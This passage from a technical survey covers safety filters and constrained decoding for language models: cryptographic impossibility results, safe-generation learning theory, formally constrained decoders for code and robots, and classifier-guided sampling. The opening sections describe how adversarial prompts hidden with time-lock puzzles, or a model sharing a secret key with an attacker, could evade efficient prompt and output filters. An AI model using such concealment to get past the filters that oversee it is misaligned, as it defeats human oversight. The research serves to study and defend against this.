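Cryptography provides a different kind of hardness result. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that screens prompts to a powerful model that its users don't trust. While training the filter, its developers may query the model as often as they like. In use, the filter can't see the model's weights or internal computations, and it has to run much faster than the model. If it were not faster, Ball and colleagues argue, one could ignore the untrusted model and use the filter's computing power to run a new one.

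Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. Take any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. The theorem then states that there are a model and a source of adversarial prompts with the following properties:

- The adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful outputs.
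- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

A filter that lets the innocent prompts through will therefore also let the adversarial ones through. The model behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose it. The detailed proof uses a puzzle from 1996 that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. It is an open question whether other puzzles would also work.

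Two variants cover every polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one variant, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key, and the theorem assumes that public-key encryption exists. A further theorem, for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, shows that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a harmful prompt can too.

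An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it sees the answer as well as the prompt. But for any model with sufficiently varied outputs, the theorem shows that there are a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This result again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it holds even for filters with more computing power than the model.

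Ball and colleagues can choose the standard of harm in their proof, and they choose one that would take an enormous amount of computation to apply. They concede that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Sexual content is mostly easy to recognise, because a reader can tell that a scene is explicit without having to work it out. The theorem is more relevant to programs and long plans, whose effects may be hard to foresee.

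Ball and colleagues also admit that their models are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorems. However, their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot achieve safety goes further than the proofs, which show that some possible models defeat such filters, but not that ordinary training ever produces one.

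*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt it, at least for the output theorem. From one token to the next, a standard language model keeps only the text and whatever it can recompute from it. Unless factoring is easy, such a model can't write a random large number followed by its prime factors, because it would have to factor the number after writing it. An ordinary program can pick the factors first and store them while it writes out their product.

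Arnon and colleagues prove more generally that token-by-token generators with very little private memory can't produce properly encrypted public-key messages or hide such messages in innocent-looking text. Ball and colleagues' output theorem uses a model that must keep a newly generated secret in memory while it writes, which an ordinary language model probably couldn't do by itself. It might be able to meet the theorem's requirements with a secret stored in its weights, a code interpreter, or long reasoning hidden from the filter.

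### Guides that read hidden states

Some guides read the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally at each token. Ball and colleagues' theorems about prompt filters don't apply to these guides, because they assume the filter can't access the model's internals. Access could help because, in their proof, the model has to solve the puzzle before it can follow the concealed instruction, so the instruction must appear somewhere in its computation. A guide might detect it there without solving the puzzle itself.

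This removes an obstacle but doesn't provide a guarantee. The theorems don't imply that a guide can recognise a harmful instruction among thousands of numbers, especially if the model represents it in a form absent from the guide's training data.

A guide that reads only the text can also get around the prompt theorem, because the harmful answer may be in plain language even if the request was not. The output theorem applies to this guide because it covers any efficient procedure, including a very large neural network, whose verdict depends only on the prompt and the output. A guide that reads hidden states during generation also falls outside the output theorem, since hidden states can contain information that the text does not reveal.

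Pachet and Roy's theorem still applies, because computing the exact value is #P-hard even for an algorithm that receives a complete description of the model. The undecidability results also hold regardless of what information the decoder can access. Access to hidden states may therefore improve a guide's estimates of the value, but it does not make exact values easy to compute in every case.

### Learning what is harmful from examples

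The discussion so far has assumed that someone could specify the policy. Nobody has a complete rule for "sexualised", so developers train guides on examples. Learning theory describes what training on examples can achieve, even with unlimited computing time.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this question for generation without any notion of harm. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that each eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm must output a new string, and it gets no feedback on whether that string was right. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are unseen strings of the chosen language.

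Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that identifying the language, which means eventually settling on the right candidate, is impossible in general. If all the examples so far are even numbers, the language could be the even numbers or all the integers. Naming the language therefore risks a mistake, but generating another even number is correct either way. Because the algorithm is this cautious, it may end up using only a small part of the language.

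"From some point on" can also mean after an enormous number of examples. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in their own *Language Generation in the Limit*, study how many examples are enough when the list of candidate languages is finite. For context-free languages, which include JSON's syntax, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number from the grammars, even with only two candidates. For the simpler regular languages, the number can be doubly exponential. With four candidates over a two-letter alphabet, each described by a machine with ten states, the upper bound they prove is $2^{10{,}000}$ examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) finds that the number for context-free languages remains uncomputable with noisy examples, prompts or feedback. A decoder that already has the grammar needs no examples because it doesn't have to infer the rules.

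*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second unknown language, $H$, which contains the harmful strings. The adversary now reveals labelled examples from both the valid language $K$ and $H$. The algorithm must eventually output only new strings that are in $K$ but not in $H$. If there are no such strings, or only finitely many, it must settle on a refusal. A valid example may still be unsafe, because the adversary may later reveal the same string as harmful.

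Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that this is at least as hard as identifying a language, and therefore impossible in general. They use a safe generator to find out which of two candidate languages is larger. If all integers are valid and the even numbers are harmful, the generator will eventually produce odd numbers. If the even numbers are valid and all integers are harmful, it has nothing safe to produce. We could compare all the candidates this way and always guess the smallest one that fits the examples.

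Knowing which candidates are larger is not quite enough. Suppose the target language is the set of all integers, and the other candidates are "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on. After any finite number of examples, some smaller candidate still fits. An adversary who reveals the integers slowly enough can make the procedure guess wrong infinitely often, even if every comparison is correct.

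The impossibility result holds despite this gap, because Anastasopoulos and colleagues also prove it directly. As a simple example, suppose every positive integer is valid, and the harmful numbers are either all of them, or the even numbers plus every odd number up to some limit. The adversary starts with a low limit. If the algorithm stops offering odd numbers above the limit, the adversary leaves the limit where it is, and the algorithm has failed to use infinitely many safe numbers. If the algorithm offers an odd number above the limit, such as 7, the adversary raises the limit above that number. If this continues forever, every number is harmful, but the algorithm never settles on refusing.

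This argument relies on cases in which no safe strings remain. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that safe generation is possible if every possible pair of $K$ and $H$ leaves infinitely many safe strings. Their algorithm makes a cautiously small guess at $K$ and a cautiously large guess at $H$, and outputs only strings in the first guess and outside the second. Safe generation is also possible if only finitely many valid strings are harmful, since all of these eventually appear as examples and the algorithm never repeats an example. They conclude that narrow definitions of harm are easier to enforce than broad ones, and note that a ban on every string containing the word "bomb" should be easy to obey.

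The setting is also harder than the one in which developers train a guide, because the adversary never confirms that a string is safe, whereas developers usually collect examples of both safe and unsafe texts. Gold showed that examples of both kinds can make identification possible where examples of one kind cannot. If every string eventually appears with a correct label, the learner can keep guessing the first candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far, and it will eventually settle on the right one, though it won't know when it has done so.

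## Systems that enforce formally defined meaning exactly

Some kinds of meaning have a precise written definition. The rules of a programming language determine whether a program adds a number to a true-or-false value, and the rules of a puzzle determine whether a move is legal. A decoder can enforce properties like these soundly, and researchers have built systems that do this for computer programs, plans and robot movements.

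### The completability check

The systems differ in their details, but most of them run some version of this loop:

1. The base model computes the probabilities of the next token, and the software picks a candidate.
2. A checker works out whether the text so far, with the candidate added, is a completable prefix.
3. If it is, the software appends the candidate and returns to step 1. If it isn't, the software masks the candidate and picks another.
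4. If the candidate is the end token, the checker tests the finished text instead, and generation stops only if the text complies.

Suppose a model has to list at most three positive integers that total 100, and has written "60, 30," so far. The third number must be 10. If the next candidate is the digit 2, the list becomes "60, 30, 2", which breaks no rule yet but can't become a valid answer. Stopping leaves the total at 92, another digit raises it to at least 110, and the list can't have a fourth number. The decoder therefore masks every digit except 1. After the 1 it allows only a 0, and then only the end token.

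A decoder that checked only for broken rules would have accepted the 2 and then had no valid way to continue. Whether a digit is allowed also depends on how much room is left. Directly after "60," the digit 5 is allowed, because the list could continue "5, 35".

A prefix checker can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a hopeless prefix, the decoder wastes time and may get stuck, but it still can't return a forbidden output, because step 4 tests the finished text. Nagy and colleagues prove that the loop is sound whenever this final test is sound, however bad the prefix checker is. If the checker rejects a completable prefix, the decoder loses permitted outputs. With a checker that never does this, they prove that the two most common sampling methods still produce every permitted output at least as often as the base model would. (The proportions among the permitted outputs can still change,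 as with any masking.)

### Programs with the right types or the right result

The lists in the example are short enough to check with a little arithmetic, but a half-written program usually has infinitely many completions, so the checker needs a finite description of them. ChopChop, built by Nagy and colleagues, uses descriptions that refer to themselves, such as "a sum is either an integer or a sum followed by a plus sign and an integer". The user supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, functions that delete rule-breaking programs from such a description. After each candidate token, ChopChop builds the description of all programs that start with the current text, applies the pruners, and checks whether any programs are left.

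Nagy and colleagues tested this on two properties. The first was equivalence, where the model had to rewrite a short program without changing what it computed. Whether two programs are equivalent is undecidable in general, so the user lists rewrite rules, such as $x+y = y+x$, and ChopChop accepts only programs that these rules can reach from the original within a fixed budget. One task was to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale`. A model constrained only by a grammar computed the scaled difference and stopped before adding `start`. The equivalence check would have masked the end token at that point.

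The second property was type safety in TypeScript, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs that, for example, use a true-or-false value where a number belongs. No exact prefix checker exists for this property, so the pruner keeps every well-typed program but also lets through some prefixes that cannot be completed into one.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures. The table shows the number of successful runs. For equivalence, these are runs with the version of the prompt that included an instruction to mark where the code began and ended.

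| Constraint during decoding | Equivalent program | TypeScript that compiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 150 | 781 of 1,080 |
| Grammar only | 39 of 150 | 651 of 1,080 |
| Grammar and pruners | 124 of 150 | 932 of 1,080 |

The grammar did little to keep the models on task. One model wrote an English sentence announcing its refactored program, which the grammar accepted as code because it parsed as a series of function calls. The grammar made results worse in TypeScript because it covered only part of the language and blocked some programs that would have compiled. An earlier tool built specifically for TypeScript's types covers more of the language and succeeded in 1,035 of 1,080 runs.

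Soundness does not guarantee that the decoder will produce an output. Most of the constrained runs that failed did so because the decoder found no valid program within its 150-second limit and returned nothing. The guarantee also covers only the property in the specification. A TypeScript program counted as a success if it compiled, even if, for example, it was supposed to find the next perfect square and found something else. The rewrite rules also do not cover every equivalence. Among 600 programs written without the equivalence check, Nagy and colleagues found 8 that could be considered equivalent to the original but could not be shown to be so with the rules.

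### Legal plans and correct plans

*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) distinguishes between obeying the rules and solving the problem. One of its tests is Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of coloured blocks. A plan is valid if every move is legal; for example, the hand can't pick up a block while holding another. A valid plan is correct if it also produces the required arrangement.

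One system writes its rules as an answer set grammar, which is an ordinary grammar with logical conditions attached. The conditions can express rules that an ordinary grammar can't, such as "the text must contain equally many a's, b's and c's", and can refer to background facts, such as which block is on the table. As the model writes, the software keeps every possible parse of the text so far. It allows a token if at least one of these parses can continue with that token without violating a condition. A logic solver checks the conditions. Any finished text therefore satisfies all of them. In the reported experiments, this left between 1 and 15 tokens to choose from at each step.

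On 50 Blocksworld problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced no valid plans without constraints. With the constraints, all of its plans were valid, but only 6% were correct. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the constraints raised the share of valid plans from 40% to 100% and the share of correct plans from 30% to 40%. Most of the valid plans moved blocks without reaching the goal.

Adding the goal to the rules would require a new grammar for every problem, so Albinhassan and colleagues instead combine the constraints with a tree search, which tries many legal plans and scores each one by its estimated distance from the goal. This raised the share of correct plans to 76% for the small model and 98% for the large one. On the full set of 600 problems, the figures were 74.0% and 96.8%, while OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 98.5% without constraints. The constraints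 guarantee that these plans are valid under the written rules, but how often they are correct has only been measured.

The search also requires a way to score finished plans. In Blocksworld, a program can do this by comparing the final arrangement with the required one.

### When the solver has no answer

A C program can pass every type check and still crash. For example, a function that takes a number `num`, requests memory, and stores `16 / num` there will fail if `num` is zero or no memory is available. To rule out such failures, a checker has to track the possible values of each variable along every path through the program. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGDECODE* that ChopChop's descriptions are poorly suited to this because they would need a separate symbol for every combination of values.

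AGDecode attaches facts to each part of the program, such as which variables have been initialised, and puts placeholders where the model has not written anything yet. It translates all of this into logical if-then statements and passes them to the solver Z3. Z3 tries to determine whether some way of filling the placeholders avoids all three errors that AGDecode checks for: division by zero, use of uninitialised variables, and access through a null pointer (one that points to no valid memory).

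Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is exact if the solver always returns a correct yes or no. By Rice's theorem, no solver can do this for every C program unless memory is bounded, and in practice Z3 sometimes returns "unknown" or times out. When that happens, the decoder in conservative mode rejects the token, which keeps the method sound but excludes some safe programs. In speculative mode, it accepts the token. Each later check covers the whole text so far, so a later success also verifies the tokens accepted without a verdict. Until then there is no guarantee, and a program whose last check times out never gets one.

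The experiments used speculative mode. CodeLlama-13B wrote C functions for 77 programming tasks at three temperatures, with a five-second limit on each check. Of roughly 11,800 checks, 23% timed out, many of them in the middle of an expression. After the model has written `arr[i`, for example, the index could still be `i`, `i + 1`, or another variable whose name starts with `i`, and the solver has to consider all of these. The check is often easy again once the statement is complete.

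The evidence that AGDecode makes programs safer is thin. Maghera and colleagues report how long the checks took, but not what share of the finished programs was free of the three errors. They do show that the checker can detect a missing null check. When they deleted the line in a generated sorting function that stops the program if the array pointer `arr` is null, the checker blocked the opening bracket of the first array access. But their version of the system lacks a full model of memory, so a program that passes every check may still read past the end of an array.

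### Rules about a robot's movements

Some robots run on models much like language models, but with tokens that stand for actions such as "move ahead" or "turn left". The rules restrict where the robot goes, so a list of forbidden tokens cannot enforce a rule such as "stay out of the bedroom". Whether "move ahead" breaks that rule depends on where the robot is. The decoder therefore needs a model of the robot's motion to predict where each action leads.

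*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) expresses a robot's safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "always stay outside these regions". It predicts the robot's next position for each possible action. Hard masking removes every action whose predicted position breaks a rule. A softer version reweights the actions by how well they satisfy the rules, so unsafe actions remain possible.

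*Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, the research team's own summary, reports tests of three robot models in simulated homes. The unmodified robots kept out of forbidden areas in about 72–77% of runs and stayed within permitted areas in about 68–78%. Hard masking raised both figures to about 100% but lowered task success by 5–10%. With the softer version, the robots followed the rules in about 80–95% of runs and usually lost no more than 3% in task success.

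Looking one step ahead is enough for these rules because the simulated robot can always turn on the spot, so it never has to enter a forbidden area. It can fail when there is a deadline. If a robot must reach its charger within 150 steps, driving away from it breaks no rule until there isn't enough time to get back. The digit 2 in "60, 30, 2" causes the same problem.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, enforce rules with deadlines with the help of a backup controller, a separate program designed only to satisfy the rule. They simulate each possible action, followed by the backup controller's actions until the deadline, and allow the action if the simulated path satisfies the rule. As long as the backup controller could satisfy the rule from the current position, its own next action passes this test, so the robot always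 has at least one allowed action.

In one demonstration, a robot was instructed to find an alarm clock. The unmodified robot went straight to the bedroom and found one. When a rule required it to dock at its charger in time and never enter the bedroom, it docked first and then found another clock in the bathroom. In a larger test, the rule required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps while avoiding two others. The robot satisfied this rule in all 200 runs for each of six combinations of robot model and backup controller. The unmodified models, which were not given the rule, never satisfied it.

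The proof of this result assumes that the backup controller can satisfy the rule from the starting position and that the robot moves exactly as the simulation predicts. In the simulation, the robot is a point that moves exactly 0.2 metres or turns exactly 6 or 30 degrees. The method also needs a floor plan and the location of every region in the rule, and it assumes that nothing in the home moves. A slipping wheel or a shifted sofa can make the prediction wrong. If that leaves no allowed action, the backup controller takes over, but the guarantee no longer holds. Kapoor and colleagues likewise promise compliance only "under assumed dynamics". One advantage of their softer version is that an action stays available even if the motion model wrongly classifies it as unsafe.

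### What exact enforcement costs

A decoder can force a model into a position from which it recovers badly, even when a valid completion exists. In one of Nagy and colleagues' examples, a model declares a variable as constant and later starts to write a line that changes it. The type checker blocks that line, but the mistake is in the declaration, which the decoder has already accepted. The model can still finish the program, but only in a different way. At best, it fills the space with comments or other useless but legal code, and at worst it produces deeply nested arithmetic until the checker runs out of time.

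How often this happens can depend on the order of symbols in a language's syntax. In C, `arr[0]` and `*arr` both read the first element of an array. If the decoder blocks the bracket in `arr[0]`, the model can still turn `arr` into a test for a null pointer. In `*arr`, the star comes first, and Maghera and colleagues found that almost all such programs were bound to fail once the star was written. Going back and rewriting would help, but their system could not do that.

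Constraints also put a model in situations that are rare in its training data. Yüksel and Aksaray measured how often each robot still found a laptop while obeying the rule about regions. For a model trained only by imitating demonstrations, the success rate fell from 81.5% to 71.5% with one backup controller and to 59% with the other. For a model also trained by trial and error, it fell from 100% to 99% and 95.5%. The choice of backup controller matters because the method, though sound, blocks any action that the chosen controller could not recover from, even if a better one could.

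The time these checks add varies widely between systems. ChopChop added 49 to 173 milliseconds per token to a model that takes 81 milliseconds per token without it. AGDecode took a median of one to two seconds to approve a token, but usually rejected one in a few milliseconds. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking every token is mostly infeasible with their method, and suggest checking at the end of each statement instead. SEM-CTRL's rule checks took 36 seconds per Blocksworld problem and 123 seconds per problem on artificial letter strings, which have much deeper parse trees. But its search used 589 tokens per Blocksworld problem, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini.

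A better base model shortens the search. After training on Blocksworld examples, the small Llama model tried 13 plans on average before finding a correct one, down from 71.

### What ordinary prose lacks

All of these systems have a written specification, a checker that can apply it to a finished output, and some way to look far enough ahead. All three are occasionally available for prose. If a chatbot must name the winner of the 2020 World Series, the decoder can look up the answer in a database and mask every token that doesn't lead to "Los Angeles Dodgers". Formal mathematical proofs meet these requirements in part, since a program can check a finished proof.

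For a love scene, there is no formal specification of what counts as explicit, so a solver has nothing to apply. Looking ahead would be the easy part, because later sentences can't undo an explicit passage once the model has written it.

A perfect completability check for truthfulness would be sound, but it would give the model almost no guidance as it writes. Nearly every false statement can still become part of a true one, like the sentence about the Great Wall and the Moon, so the check would let the model write the whole false statement and only prevent it from ending there.

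A developer can get both a specification and a checker by forbidding every text that a certain classifier scores above 0.5. This does not provide lookahead, because no known method can determine both quickly and exactly whether a half-finished text has a continuation that would score 0.5 or below. Rejection sampling would still be sound, but it is an output filter with retries.

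## Experiments with classifier-guided sampling

When nobody can write the policy as a formal rule, the decoder has to rely on a guide's value estimates. Methods differ in how they turn these estimates into probabilities, which affects how safe the output becomes and how much harm a wrong estimate does.

### Bayes' rule, one token at a time

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, set out to give a model's text some attribute, such as a formal tone, without retraining the model. Let $a$ stand for the event that the finished text has the attribute. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token $v$ given $a$ is

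$$P(v \mid y_{<t}, a) \propto P(a \mid y_{<t}v)\, P(v \mid y_{<t}).$$

The second factor comes directly from the base model. The first is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. If the attribute is safety, this is the value, and the rule gives the conditioned distribution. (Guidance of image models starts from the same rule.)

FUDGE trains a classifier to estimate the first factor. Every prefix of a labelled text becomes a training example with the label of the finished text. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute, even if the prefix shows no sign of it yet.

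In one test, the model had to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, it had to write a second that had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate classifier for each requirement on ten million texts sampled from the base model, GPT-2 Medium, and multiplied their estimates. The unmodified model never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time because the checker was stricter about metre and rhyme than he was. In one couplet, FUDGE had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable. It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

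Yang and Klein note that a decoder could enforce metre and rhyme perfectly by masking words that break them, but this wouldn't work for a topic or a formal tone. They also say FUDGE cannot fully guarantee an attribute. The classifier's estimates are approximate, and to save time the decoder considers only the 200 most probable next tokens, which may all be bad.

### Safety against closeness to the base model

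Other methods start from a trade-off. The decoder should make a safe ending likely, but it should also stay close to the base model, whose probabilities reflect what it has learned about grammar, facts and style. The usual measure of how far a distribution $q$ has moved from the base model $\pi$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)},$$

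which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. At each step, the decoder looks for the $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_v q(v)V(v) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $V(v)$ is the value once token $v$ has been added. A larger $\lambda$ makes departures from the base model cheaper. To solve this, define $\pi_g(v) = \pi(v)e^{\lambda V(v)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The expression above then equals

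$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_g)\right].$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = \pi_g$. So the best choice is to multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, which is the exponential reweighting introduced earlier.

Applying the same trade-off to whole outputs gives the optimum that fine-tuning with human feedback also aims for. That optimum multiplies the probability of every safe output by $e^{\lambda}$ and leaves the unsafe ones unchanged before rescaling. Sampling from it exactly, one token at a time, requires multiplying each token's probability by $1 + (e^{\lambda}-1)V$, which approaches FUDGE's rule as $\lambda$ grows. The factor $e^{\lambda V}$ is a shortcut, but Einbinder and colleagues show that it can still control average safety. If the sampler adjusts $\lambda$ at each step so that the average value of the next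 token is at least $c$, finished outputs are safe with probability at least $c$.

Value-filtered decoding, the threshold method described earlier, replaces the condition on the average with a condition on every token. It uses the distribution closest to the base model among those that give zero probability to tokens whose value is below $c$.

### One step by hand

Suppose the base model is choosing between three tokens. It usually picks A, but a text that continues with A ends safely only 20% of the time.

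| | A | B | C | Safety if the base model then finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | |
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.455 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Exponential weighting, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by its value, giving 0.12, 0.24 and 0.095, and divides these products by their sum, 0.455. For exponential weighting, the factors are $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, $e^{1.6} \approx 5.0$ and $e^{1.9} \approx 6.7$. The threshold removes A and rescales B and C. The last column is the average value under each set of probabilities.

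The threshold gives the safest result here but moves furthest from the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.92, compared with 0.23 for Bayes' rule and 0.20 for exponential weighting. If we raise $\lambda$ to about 5.5, exponential weighting matches the threshold's safety of 0.84 with a slightly smaller divergence of 0.81, and it still picks A 4% of the time. The threshold never picks A, so it loses every safe text that begins with A, or 26% of the safe texts the base model would have written.

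Three other published methods are variations on these rules. In Einbinder and colleagues' implementations, they work as follows:

- Controlled decoding draws a batch of candidate tokens from the base model, applies exponential weighting to them, and samples one.
- ARGS adds $w$ times the value to each likely token's probability and always takes the token with the highest total. In the example it would pick B every time with $w = 1$ and C every time with $w = 2$.
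- CARDS draws candidates one at a time. It always accepts a candidate whose value reaches a target, and it accepts others with a probability that falls exponentially with the shortfall. The target rises as the text gets longer. With a target of 0.8 and their settings, it would accept A about once in 400 tries.

### Repeating the step

The safety of 0.67 under Bayes' rule assumes that the decoder intervenes once and the base model writes the rest. If the decoder applies the rule at every token with exact values, safety rises to 1. Each step multiplies the base model's probability by the new value divided by the old one, and over a whole text these ratios cancel:

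$$\frac{V_1}{V_0} \times \frac{V_2}{V_1} \times \cdots \times \frac{V_T}{V_{T-1}} = \frac{V_T}{V_0}.$$

The final value $V_T$ is 1 for a safe text and 0 for an unsafe one, so unsafe texts get probability 0 and every safe text becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/V_0$. Thresholding with exact values also produces a safe text with probability 1, but it doesn't preserve the proportions among safe texts. Exponential weighting doesn't rule out unsafe texts, because with $\lambda = 2$ an unsafe final token keeps about 14% of its weight relative to a safe one.

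Exact values are generally too hard to compute, and the argument doesn't hold for learned values. A classifier rarely gives an unsafe text a score of exactly 0. If the last token is equally likely to complete a safe text with a score of 0.95 or an unsafe one with a score of 0.05, the decoder completes the unsafe text 5% of the time. Small errors can also build up. Suppose a guide scores polite filler words 2% higher than other words, although they don't affect safety. A text with 200 of these words would become about 50 times more likely relative to a text with none.

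Einbinder and colleagues trained a guide that ranked texts well by safety, but its scores differed from the actual frequency of safe endings by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. With a cut-off of 0.5, it caught about 70% of the unsafe responses on one dataset and, late in the text, 59% on another.

### Writing several texts in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo uses more computation to correct for a guide's errors. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapt it to language models. In its simplest form, the decoder writes $K$ texts at once:

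1. The base model adds one token to each text.
2. The guide scores each text, and the decoder gives it a weight equal to its new score divided by its previous one.
3. The decoder draws $K$ texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights. It can draw the same text more than once, so promising texts multiply and poor ones drop out.
4. At the last token, a checker for finished outputs takes the guide's place, and the decoder returns one text drawn according to the final weights.

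With the three tokens above, about 600 of 1,000 texts would continue with A, 300 with B and 100 with C. After step 3, about 264 copies with A, 527 with B and 209 with C would remain, in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the ideal guide for this procedure is the exact value, up to a constant factor. A poor guide still leads to the right distribution if $K$ is large enough, because the final weights come from the checker. But with a small $K$, all the texts may already be heading for an unsafe ending, and copying them doesn't help. The result is only as good as the checker, which for a semantic property is usually another classifier.

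Zhao and colleagues looked for rare toxic outputs, which is useful for testing a model, and steering away from toxicity uses the same mathematics. They sampled stories from a small model, aiming for ones that a classifier rated as toxic with more than 99% confidence. Plain rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Sequential Monte Carlo came close to the correct distribution, and it needed far fewer texts when the guide also helped to choose each token.

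They also measured how far the distribution of single texts written with the Bayes step and a learned guide is from the correct one. The target was a softer version of the conditioned distribution, which multiplies each story's probability by the classifier's toxicity score. The KL divergence was 1.1 when they trained the guide with their own method and 3.2 when they used FUDGE's. Roughly, a typical story was about three times as likely as it should have been with their method and 25 times with FUDGE's. For one-star product reviews, the divergences were 0.55 with their method and 1.0 with FUDGE's. How the guide is trained can thus matter a great deal even when the decoding rule is the same.

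### Looking ahead with a quick draft

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem et al., 2025) needs only a classifier for finished texts, not a guide trained for partial ones. For each likely next token, a small auxiliary model quickly drafts a continuation, and the classifier scores the draft.

One draft says little about all the ways a text could continue, so the method also estimates the scores of similar texts. It considers texts in which other words might replace each word of the draft, and computes the average of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the classifier. The classifier's gradient shows how its score would change if the embeddings changed slightly. For a draft $s$, the estimated value is

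$$\phi(s) + \nabla\phi(s)\cdot(\bar{e} - e_s),$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $e_s$ is the draft's average embedding and $\bar{e}$ is the average for the similar texts. The decoder then reweights the candidate tokens by these estimates. The formula treats the classifier as a straight line near the draft, so it can be wrong if a small change of wording changes the score sharply, as adding "not" might.

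Ahmed and colleagues tested the look-ahead method on 400 prompts, half of them toxic. A Llama model with one billion parameters generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each prompt. Without steering, at least one of the ten was toxic for 37.25% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling, which generates several complete texts and keeps the one with the best score, reduced this to 2.75%. The look-ahead method reduced it to 0.25%, or one prompt in 400. Both methods made the texts slightly less fluent, by about the same amount.

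However, the same classifier steered the model and scored its outputs. If it gives a toxic sentence a low toxicity score, the decoder can produce that sentence and the evaluation counts it as a success. The experiment therefore shows that the method is very good at producing text that this classifier scores as low in toxicity, but not how many of the texts a person would find toxic.

### What value-filtered decoding guarantees

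Einbinder and colleagues prove two results about their threshold method, both assuming exact values. The first is a lower bound on safety. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next token, so removing the tokens with the lowest values can't reduce the average. Working backwards from the end of the text, they show that the filtered model is at least as safe as the base model from every prefix it can reach, and that after the first token it ends safely with probability at least $c$ from any such prefix.

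This floor is less informative than it looks. The method is sound with exact values, so the true probability is 1. With learned values, the proof no longer guarantees any floor, because a token can pass the filter while its true value is far below $c$.

The second result is the bound on false interventions mentioned earlier. It follows from how the odds against a safe ending, $(1-V)/V$, change during generation. Among texts that end safely, these odds stay the same on average after the next token, whatever has happened so far. For these texts, Ville's inequality therefore implies that the chance of the odds ever rising to $k$ times their starting level is at most $1/k$.

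Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time. The odds against safety then start at 1 to 9. The filter intervenes when the value drops below the threshold, and a threshold of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which is 36 times the starting level. So the filter changes at most 1 in 36 safe outputs, or 2.8%. For a base safety of $p$, the general bound is

$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

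The bound is much weaker for risky prompts and high thresholds. In the three-token example, with a base safety of 0.455 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives 120%, which rules out nothing.

To recalibrate the threshold for learned values, Einbinder and colleagues record the lowest score the guide gives at any point in each safe output of the calibration set. The filter would have changed an output if and only if this score is below the threshold. They choose the highest threshold at which the filter would have changed no more than roughly a share $\alpha$ of these outputs. With 860 safe outputs and $\alpha = 5\%$, for example, their formula allows the filter to change at most 42.

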